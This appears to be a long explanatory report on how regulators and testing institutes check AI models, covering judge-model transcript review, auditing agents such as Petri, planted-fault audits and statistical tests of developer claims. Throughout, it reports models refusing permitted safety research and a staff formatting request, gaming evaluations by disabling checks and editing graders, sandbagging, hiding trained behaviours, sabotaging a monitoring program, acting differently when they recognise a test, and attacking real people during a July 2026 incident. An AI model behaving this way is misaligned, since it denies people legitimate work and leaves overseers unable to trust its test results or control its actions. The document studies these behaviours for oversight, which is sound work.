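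Marino and Lane propose software that checks a system throughout its life and repairs any violations it finds. One program, the Inspector, would do the checking, and another, the Mechanic, would make the repairs. If the Inspector found that a training data set contained more errors than Article 10 allows, it would identify the data set and the provision, and the Mechanic would clean the data. The Inspector would then recheck the system, and the cycle would repeat until the system passed. For other violations, the Mechanic might retrain a model or edit the documentation. The cycle would run again whenever the system or the law changed.

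Marino and Lane propose this software as future research and have not built it. They say the Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, and its findings would have to be specific enough for the Mechanic to act on. They consider wrongly passing a system an especially serious error, because the Mechanic would then make no repair and the violation would remain.

The argument about scale is convincing for systems that change every week, because no authority could hire enough people to reassess all of them after each update. But automatic repair would make lenient scoring more dangerous. The cycle stops as soon as the Inspector gives a pass, and the Mechanic may change the documentation as well as the system. If rewriting a paragraph is easier than retraining a model, the software could get a pass without making the system any safer. A provider would need to limit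 which repairs count, and a regulator would want a record of every failed check as well as the final pass.

Marino and Lane intend the Inspector mainly for AI companies, but they note that a regulator or outside auditor could run it as an independent check. An outsider might have less access to the system and so be unable to say exactly what was wrong. A regulator could accept that, since it only has to identify a violation and can leave the repair to the provider.

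Even with automation, the Inspector's information still needs to be verified. Marino and Lane want software to verify information from untrusted sources, such as an outside supplier of training data, sometimes without seeing the data. For example, a provider might prove that it trained a model on a particular data set while keeping the data confidential. Researchers are exploring several methods, but Marino and Lane call this kind of verification an open problem.

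## Reading the records of model tests

An oversight body that doubts a developer's documentation can test the model directly. Most tests of AI agents end in a score, usually the share of tasks the agent completed, which doesn't show how it completed them. An agent might fix a software bug by working out what is wrong, or by copying the fix from a file that the testers forgot to remove. It might also fail a task because the test was broken and nobody could have passed it.

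How testers score shortcuts can greatly change a result. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task disallowed. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

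Faulty tests can also make scores too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents play airline customer-service staff, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the answer key had the agent cancel a booking against the airline's written policy, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The researchers measured how often 13 models solved the same task five times out of five. The average was 20.8 percent on the full test and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound tasks.

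A transcript can show which of these things happened, but there are too many for people to read. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a study of 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. If each were 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all. Testing institutes therefore use judge models for most of the reading.

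### How CAISI built its tool

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests AI models for the federal government, partly through voluntary agreements with developers. In December 2025 it described a tool it had built to search its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any rule in its instructions.

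CAISI began with deliberately over-sensitive judge models, telling them to flag, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Many of these cases were innocent, since agents mostly used the internet to install software. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff could discard false alarms later, but might never learn about a kind of cheating that the judge models did not flag.

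Staff then read flagged transcripts and refined the rubric, the written instructions that define what counts as cheating. Each benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, got its own categories, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. An "other" category covered behavior that didn't fit the rest. Where the judge models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it. They also saved their own verdicts to check later versions of the tool against them.

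The judge models also needed more context. They struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. They also mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, and became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Officials checking a developer's compliance documents have no equivalent set of correct answers to compare them against.

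In the finished tool, three judge models assess each transcript, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each one lists any cheating it finds, the messages that show it, its reasons and its confidence from 1 to 10. The tool averages the confidence scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge model's occasional mistakes, but it can also exclude real cheating that only one model spots. If one judge model gave a subtle shortcut a 9 and the others gave it a 3 and a 2, the average would be 4.7, below the threshold.

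Finally, staff confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI published.

### What the tool found

One harmless example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests verify the fixes. In one task, one of the program's built-in checks failed when certain entries overlapped, and the agent was supposed to remove the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead, and its change passed the automated tests.

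CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of the benchmark's 498 tasks with fixes of this kind, which satisfied the tests without solving the problem. It found no such fixes by the other four models. Counting the five as failures would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point, which could reverse the order of two closely matched models. Leaving these passes in the score puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage, according to CAISI's *Background*.

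The problem was bigger on a cybersecurity benchmark, where at least 4.8 percent of all attempts succeeded through cheating. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes. Across the benchmarks, unsuccessful cheating was much more common than successful cheating. Some agents edited the tests that would grade them, which didn't change their scores because the grading system restored the originals first. A regulator might care more about failed attempts to cheat than about the score.

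The search also exposed faults in CAISI's own tests. One rule had forbidden agents to look up any further information about a software flaw, although staff thought it reasonable for agents to read the program's source code. CAISI rewrote its rules, and the clearer wording also reduced the tool's false alarms. Transcripts posted by other testers showed that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. CAISI had allowed access, so scores that appeared comparable had come from tests run under different conditions.

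### The study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI gave nine models from two developers 71 cybersecurity puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle, which produced the 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the puzzles at least once. UK AISI wanted to know whether such results reflected what the models could really do.

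They first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noted anything odd. Then they used ordinary software to count messages and tool use, and to search for set phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Finally, they used a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on part of the collection. It read one message at a time and checked whether it contained the equivalent of a given statement, such as that the task was impossible with the information provided. Giving it whole transcripts had produced less reliable results.

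Simple counts revealed the most serious fault. About 30 percent of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 percent of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts, so its score was poor evidence of its ability. Such an error is especially dangerous for a body assessing a model's hacking skills, because a user who got past the refusals might find the model far more capable than its score indicated.

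Three other models often stopped working on the task without refusing outright. In 20 to 60 percent of their messages, they called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. The researchers did not fix these problems and rerun the tests, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen.

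Using the judge model to check 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 at the same rate. The researchers only spot-checked some of the model's positive and negative answers and did not calculate its precision or recall. They acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

For one of the newest models, the phrase search found an explicit refusal in 10 percent of transcripts, while the judge model flagged almost nothing. The findings may be compatible, because the judge model read only part of the collection and the researchers reported its results as a share of messages rather than transcripts. Still, anyone who saw only the judge model's results would have concluded that the tested model hardly ever refused.

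### Writing the rubric and settling disagreements

Staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations have since written a joint guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). Researchers first choose a question, prepare the transcripts and read some of them. They then narrow the question, build a tool to answer it, validate the tool and use the results. The guide's examples use Inspect Scout, open-source software that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

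A judge model may start doing the task in a transcript instead of grading it, or report something the transcript does not contain. Requiring the model to cite the relevant passage reduces such false claims and lets a person check the remaining claims quickly. Dubois and colleagues also recommend revalidating the whole tool whenever the judge model changes.

People have to write the rubric because a judge model can apply an incomplete one accurately. One team built a tool to detect refusals and compared it with human labels on 400 samples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of a possible 1. That score measured how well the judge model applied the rubric, not whether the rubric was complete. When people on the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the computer was faulty. The rubric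 did not cover this, so the team added it to the definition of a refusal.

Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Judging whether a test is fair is harder, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they compared two judge models' verdicts on the 50 airline tasks with their own. They also compared the models' verdicts with those of a team at Amazon that had checked the tasks by hand.

| Who checked the tasks | Tasks flagged as faulty | Precision | Recall |
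|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The judge models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged 12 and 9 sound ones. Their recall may be slightly overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues had automated results before deciding for themselves. The two human teams disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks, so even careful people can differ on what makes a task fair. An oversight body that relies on such verdicts needs someone with the authority to settle disputed cases and should record the reasons for each decision.

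Judge models can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove a verdict correct. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study that planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used one judge model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which gave the same verdict on 93.6 percent of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, most of them chosen because they were difficult. In 23 of these, the judge models agreed and the human label was clear, but the human verdict matched theirs in only 18 of those 23. The models would probably do better on ordinary runs.

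### Finding what every judge model missed

CAISI confirmed each case the tool flagged. This removes false alarms but does not show how many cases the tool missed, so CAISI presents its figures as lower bounds.

Suppose an institute has 10,000 transcripts and its judge models flag 150 of them. Staff read all 150 and confirm cheating in 120, so precision is 80 percent. If the other 9,850 transcripts contain 80 more cases, recall is 60 percent. If they contain 1,080 more, recall is 10 percent. Staff who read only the flagged transcripts would see the same 120 real cases and 30 false alarms either way.

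Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also reading some unflagged transcripts, much as lawyers sample the documents that a review tool sets aside. But transcripts take far longer to read than emails. Staff would need 2,000 hours to read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts of 10,000 words each. They can find more misses per hour by choosing transcripts that only just escaped a flag, or in which the agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, but they could not treat the rate of misses in such a sample as the rate for the whole collection.

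An institute can also test its judge model on known cases. For its 2026 study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI estimated how often the judge model missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. Such an estimate may be too low, because cases that people have already noticed are probably easier to spot than the rest.

Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is well above CAISI's figures, partly because CAISI counted only successful cheating.

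Asking the models about their behaviour was a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. When asked, they did not reliably report cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because it did not have full access to theirs. Outside testers can read only the reasoning that the developer provides.

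UK AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before the institute publishes any capability results. To the institute's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but it cannot rule out a case that both the judge model and the staff missed. Evidence from outside the transcripts can help reveal such cases. In July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. An investigation found that agents had taken unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

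## AI agents that audit AI models

A judge model speeds up the reading of test records, but someone still has to design each test, build the imaginary company or computer network where it takes place, and run it. An auditing agent, which is an auditor model plus the software it needs to run a test, does much of this work.

The best-documented auditing agent is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025.

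### How Petri runs an audit

An audit begins with a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. The software's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds, including one that tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The auditor model uses that one paragraph to invent the user, write the target's background instructions and start a conversation of up to 30 turns by default.

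The auditor might play a man who has not slept for four days and wants to spend his savings on a perpetual-motion machine. It can also give the target tools, such as access to the man's bank account. If the target tries to transfer the money, the auditor writes the bank's reply. The target can do no harm because the man, the bank and the money don't exist. The agents in UK AISI's July 2026 test, however, had access to the real internet.

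If the target advises the man to see a doctor, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, such as having the man mention that his doctor has declared him perfectly well. Rollback helps the auditor search for weaknesses, but it makes the results harder to count. Suppose the target remarks that the conversation looks like a test, and the auditor rolls back and tries three more branches in which the remark does not recur. The rate of voiced suspicion is 100 percent if any branch counts, zero if only the last branch counts, and 25 percent if averaged across branches. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measure all three separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

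When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or dangerous behaviour, and cites particular messages to justify each score. Running all the built-in seeds typically takes a few hours.

The scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A tester who chose harsher seeds would make every model look worse.

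Scores can also hide what a model is reacting to. When Anthropic used Petri to study whether models report wrongdoing by their employers, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. The models may just have been following a familiar kind of story, but a high score for reporting misconduct would have looked like evidence of strong ethics or of recklessness.

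### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Anthropic built Petri after using similar agents to assess its own Claude models. UK AISI received a version of Petri before its public release and used it to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the institute was examining Anthropic's new model with Anthropic's own tool.

For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional and said that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. The ranking needs outside confirmation because Anthropic's own tool put Anthropic's model first, but Anthropic made that easier by publishing the code.

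Anthropic handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with UK AISI's Red Team, which gives the institute a say in how its own tool works.

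The handover covered the software but not the models that run inside it. Users choose which models act as auditor and judge, and the documentation's sample commands use Claude models for both roles and an OpenAI model as the target. The documentation warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so an institute could lose access to its auditor model during an investigation.

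### Testing the auditors on planted faults

To find out how often an auditor misses a fault, researchers train one into a model and see whether the auditor discovers it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested an earlier agent that, like Petri, held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten to find, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

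A later experiment tested the person and the agent together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, told to repair a crashing program that monitored for dangerous AI behaviour, stopped the crashes by emptying the program's lists of things to look for. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seeds, and a researcher who had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly.

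The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two omitted it, and their average scores looked normal. Rare events barely change an average. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts contained blatant sabotage and scored 10 instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.08 points. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs stand out less. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An oversight body that receives only a developer's average audit scores could miss a saboteur.

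These saboteurs had not learned to hide, which made the test easier. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models that had learned to hide. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and was also trained not to confess to it. One type gives Anthropic's researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

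The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Giving it summaries of Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate to 30.9 percent. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58 percent.

Petri did poorly here partly because its default seeds at the time mostly gave the target chances to commit high-stakes sabotage, while many of the planted behaviours were very different. With Petri's summaries, the agent found models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found the planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. What an auditor can find depends heavily on the seeds someone has to devise.

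Good tools did not always help, either. Sheshadri and colleagues observed some agents using an effective tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. Others followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour but did not recognise it as their target.

A newer auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but the test behind these figures was easier than a regulator's task. The agent was told that every target had a planted behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. A regulator does not know whether a model has a hidden fault, and cannot accuse a developer of ten faults in the hope that one is real.

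*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a design closer to a regulator's situation. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Some models in the game sandbagged unless the tester supplied a password, and to qualify they had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. Others were harmless models that the opposing team had designed to provoke false accusations. An auditor that accused every model would do badly in this game but would have perfect recall in AuditBench.

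### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor

UK AISI used Petri to test whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. It first described the study in November 2025 and published the full paper in April 2026. Souly, Kirk and colleagues extended Petri to simulate a research assistant working inside an AI company. The assistant's tasks included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios that model was the assistant.

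The targets were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 audited all four, including itself. The researchers chose it as the auditor because it seemed the best of the models they tried in early testing.

The judge model flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Staff reviewed some of these by hand and found that all of those they checked were false alarms, usually because the target had reasonably justified a second-best choice. One would expect this result if there was no sabotage to find, but it left the researchers without real cases for tuning the judge or estimating its recall. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that these tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

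The comparison between developers was weaker still. Anthropic let the institute read its models' full reasoning, but the institute could not read GPT-5's. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but it also wrote less text when using its tools, so the institute may simply not have seen the relevant passages.

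Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research in the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from institute staff to help format the scenario descriptions for the study, on the grounds that the research involved deception. An oversight body that relies on a developer's model is therefore subject to that model's refusals.

The institute later widened the tests to 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage, and the judge's flags were again errors. The institute also added a second test, in which the target took over a job that another model had already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, and Opus 4.6 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. The ordinary audit had shown no difference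 between these models. It is unclear how well the second test predicts behavior in real use, since a model may rarely inherit a sabotaged job.

### Claude Opus 5 as auditor, judge and target

The most serious conduct in UK AISI's July 2026 incident came from Claude Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity exercise, it tried to attack real, uninvolved people, whom it described in its reasoning as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) examined why this happened and whether other models would do the same.

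To compare models, the researchers used an internal version of Petri with 100 scenarios. Each scenario put the target model in a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, to measure how far it would go towards attacking outsiders. The researchers ran eight models two to five times per scenario, for a total of 3,100 runs, with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. This time they could read the full reasoning of every model, including OpenAI's.

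Claude Opus 5 was the auditor in every run and classified all the outputs. It was also one of the eight targets.

| Target model | Runs | Reached the final stage of an unauthorised attack | Stated in its reasoning that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
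| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst. Six of the eight models reached the final stage at least once, so the incident was not a fluke. The four models at the bottom are too close to rank. The figure for Mythos 5.1, for example, comes from a single run. Opus 4.8's result may be too favorable because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

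A low figure does not always reflect restraint. When Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly described it as harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome.

The study's list of limitations does not mention Opus 5's double role, although a judge model may favour models that resemble it. The main result probably holds despite this, because Opus 5 gave by far the worst result to another Anthropic model and one of the best to an OpenAI model, so it was not simply favouring Anthropic's models. Opus 5's own result of 1 percent is harder to accept without a second judge. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used auditors from two developers and judges from three. UK AISI could have a model from another company reclassify the existing transcripts. This would cost much less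 than rerunning the tests, but it would not show whether a different auditor would have drawn out different behaviour.

The researchers also replayed the incident in simulation, inserting up to 16 clarifications into the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on. These clarified that the people involved were real and unconnected with the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although its usual answer when asked directly was that the attack would harm real people. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

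Most of the other models Järviniemi and colleagues tested showed a similar gap, though its size depended on how the question was worded. An auditor that only interviewed these models about right and wrong would have received reassuring answers. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence for this indirect because they lack information about how the developers trained the models. They also caution that their findings come only from cybersecurity exercises and depend heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

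Small changes to the instructions can also produce large changes in the results. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier UK AISI report, used the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack. Astra made the most serious kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence putting anything not listed as a permitted target off limits, it did so in 4 of 49. A regulator could accurately report either figure, so it would need to publish the instructions along with the rate.

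### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than it would in real use. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test. Let $m_r$ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $m_u$ its rate in the others. The rate that a tester observes is:

$$r = a\,m_r + (1-a)\,m_u$$

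An oversight body mostly wants to know $m_u$, the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, because this is the best guide to what the model will do when nobody is testing it. But the body measures $r$, the rate of misbehaviour across all tests. Suppose a new model and its predecessor both misbehave 60 percent of the time when they do not recognise a test, and the new model never misbehaves when it does recognise one. If the predecessor recognised no tests and the new model recognises half of them, the observed rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, although the new model is no safer.

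Anthropic's newer models raise this problem. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Under the simple assumptions above, a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 would have to recognise about 98 percent of the tests to score 1 percent. If Opus 5 recognised fewer than that, some of its improvement was real. But nobody can measure $a$ precisely, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

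Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse, because a model that believes everything around it is fake may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate what it would do in a real exercise. But some of these statements may have been excuses. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues found that the model sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation and sometimes invented them. It once called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the string had 64.

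The institute uses AI tools to detect these remarks about simulation. Astra's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models that the tools sometimes missed the remarks when they analysed whole transcripts, so the researchers had to assess each message separately. They also gave the auditor simple tools for details it often got wrong and more turns to correct its mistakes.

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the environment, such as a user who talks oddly or a program that gives inconsistent answers. Better software can remove many of these. For the April study, UK AISI's researchers took tasks from their staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran them in their simulation. They showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

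The same models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work by the task itself, often because the stakes were so high. Removing the high stakes would defeat the purpose of the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion need not invalidate the results if an equally sensitive real task would also make the model suspicious. Their argument is reasonable, but hard to check before companies give models such tasks.

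*Petri 2.0* added a second model that reviews the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one seems implausible. Together with more realistic seeds, this cut the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, equivalent to a drop from 20 percent of tests recognised to about 10 or 11 percent. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models appear to have missed these opportunities, which earns the same good score as recognising and declining them.

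Newer methods make audits more realistic by drawing on how models are actually used. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs tests with a model's real background instructions and surrounding software. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from the transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor has less to invent.

Until such methods work reliably, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognised the test, because it may last only as long as the model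 thinks someone is watching.

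## Proposals for testing developers' claims with frontier models

An auditing agent such as Petri looks for anything a model might do wrong. An oversight body often has the narrower job of deciding whether to believe a developer's particular claim. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this with frontier models, the most capable AI models available. Their proposals differ mainly in who would run the tests, who would pay and who would make the final decision.

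### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer selling a health chatbot tells a regulator that, when users describe heart attack symptoms, the chatbot fails in under 1 percent of cases to tell them to call an ambulance. The regulator would start by splitting this claim into parts it can check separately and listing the evidence each part needs. A language model can draft the list in minutes, though someone with medical training should review it.

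| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | What AI tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tested chatbot is the one on sale | Version records, access to both | Put the same questions to both and compare the answers |
| The developer's definition of a failure is sensible | Its scoring instructions, a doctor's opinion | Find cases the instructions do not cover |
| The failure rate is under 1 percent | Several hundred test conversations | Play the patients and score the answers |
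| The tests resemble real use | A random sample of real conversations | Sort them by length, language and symptoms |

The third part is a matter of arithmetic. If the chatbot fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The regulator wants $n$ to be large enough that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 percent would get through at most 5 percent of the time:

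$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So 299 conversations without a failure support the claim at 95 percent confidence. A test that allows one failure needs 473 conversations, and one that allows two failures needs 628. The regulator has to choose the test in advance, because adding conversations after each failure would give a bad chatbot several chances to pass.

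The shortest test would often reject honest developers' claims. A chatbot that fails in 0.5 percent of conversations meets the claim, but it has about a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 conversations. In a test of 3,000 conversations that allows 20 failures, the same chatbot would have about a 92 percent chance of passing, and one that fails in 1 percent of conversations would still have less than a 5 percent chance. People would need 500 hours to hold 3,000 ten-minute conversations, while AI models could hold them in an afternoon.

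But the formula holds only if the conversations are independent and the judge model notices every failure. If the auditor model writes 300 variations on ten stories, the regulator has closer to ten independent trials than 300. If the judge model misses a fifth of the failures, 299 clean results support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.25 percent, and the regulator would need 373 to support a claim of below 1 percent.

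The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.2 percent of short conversations and 20 percent of long ones. If 95 percent of real conversations are short, its overall failure rate is about 1.2 percent, so the claim is false. Yet if the auditor model held only short conversations, the chatbot would pass the 299-conversation test more often than not. Running 30,000 short conversations would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

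Before deciding, the regulator should let people with a reason to find mistakes challenge the result. The developer might show that some of the "failures" involved users who had already called an ambulance. A patients' group might object that the simulated patients all had crushing chest pain, even though many women have less typical symptoms during a heart attack. A model from another company could rescore the transcripts, and a doctor could settle the cases where the two models disagree.

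Officials must then decide whether the failure rate is acceptable, which testing cannot determine. They may consider a rate of 0.8 percent too high even if the developer's claim is true.

### Claims too vague to test

Developers already split some of their claims into parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend) into eight claims, some with several sub-claims. One is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which no number of trials could confirm or refute. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which provides some challenge but is hardly independent, since Anthropic developed Claude.

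Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are typically too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders work as scientists do, by forming their own hypotheses about a risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy whatever works, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator is good or just friendly to the developer.

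Cotra admits that METR has not fully met this standard. Its report on the July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face described the methods but left out the prompts and code. This omission matters in an investigation that relies on AI tools, because small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model finds.

Her argument is convincing for catastrophic risks, which nobody yet knows how to measure. Testing one claim at a time still suits ordinary products, where a regulator can require the developer to state a number.

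### Cheaper measurement and specialised models

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who runs the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce, argues that governments can regulate only what they can measure. They could set fuel-efficiency standards for cars because a machine that simulates the resistance of a road gives repeatable readings. Once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular operators, those operators began to repair major leaks within days.

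Steinhardt also argues that regulators find it easier to require a practice once it is cheap, and that testing AI agents is still expensive. METR, for instance, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests.

To lower the cost, Steinhardt wants to train models specifically for oversight. He points out that many oversight problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding an ordinary-looking message that leads a chatbot to recommend self-harm may take an enormous search, but a judge model can usually confirm that a given message does so. Trainers can therefore automatically reward a model for each confirmed message it finds, much as developers train models on mathematics problems with known answers. Transluce used this method to find that an open-weight model tended to recommend self-harm to users.

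Small models may be enough for some of this work. Transluce trained one with 8 billion parameters to describe what makes individual units in a neural network respond, and it did this better than GPT-4, a far larger model. If that holds more widely, an oversight body could examine a developer's best model without an equally powerful one.
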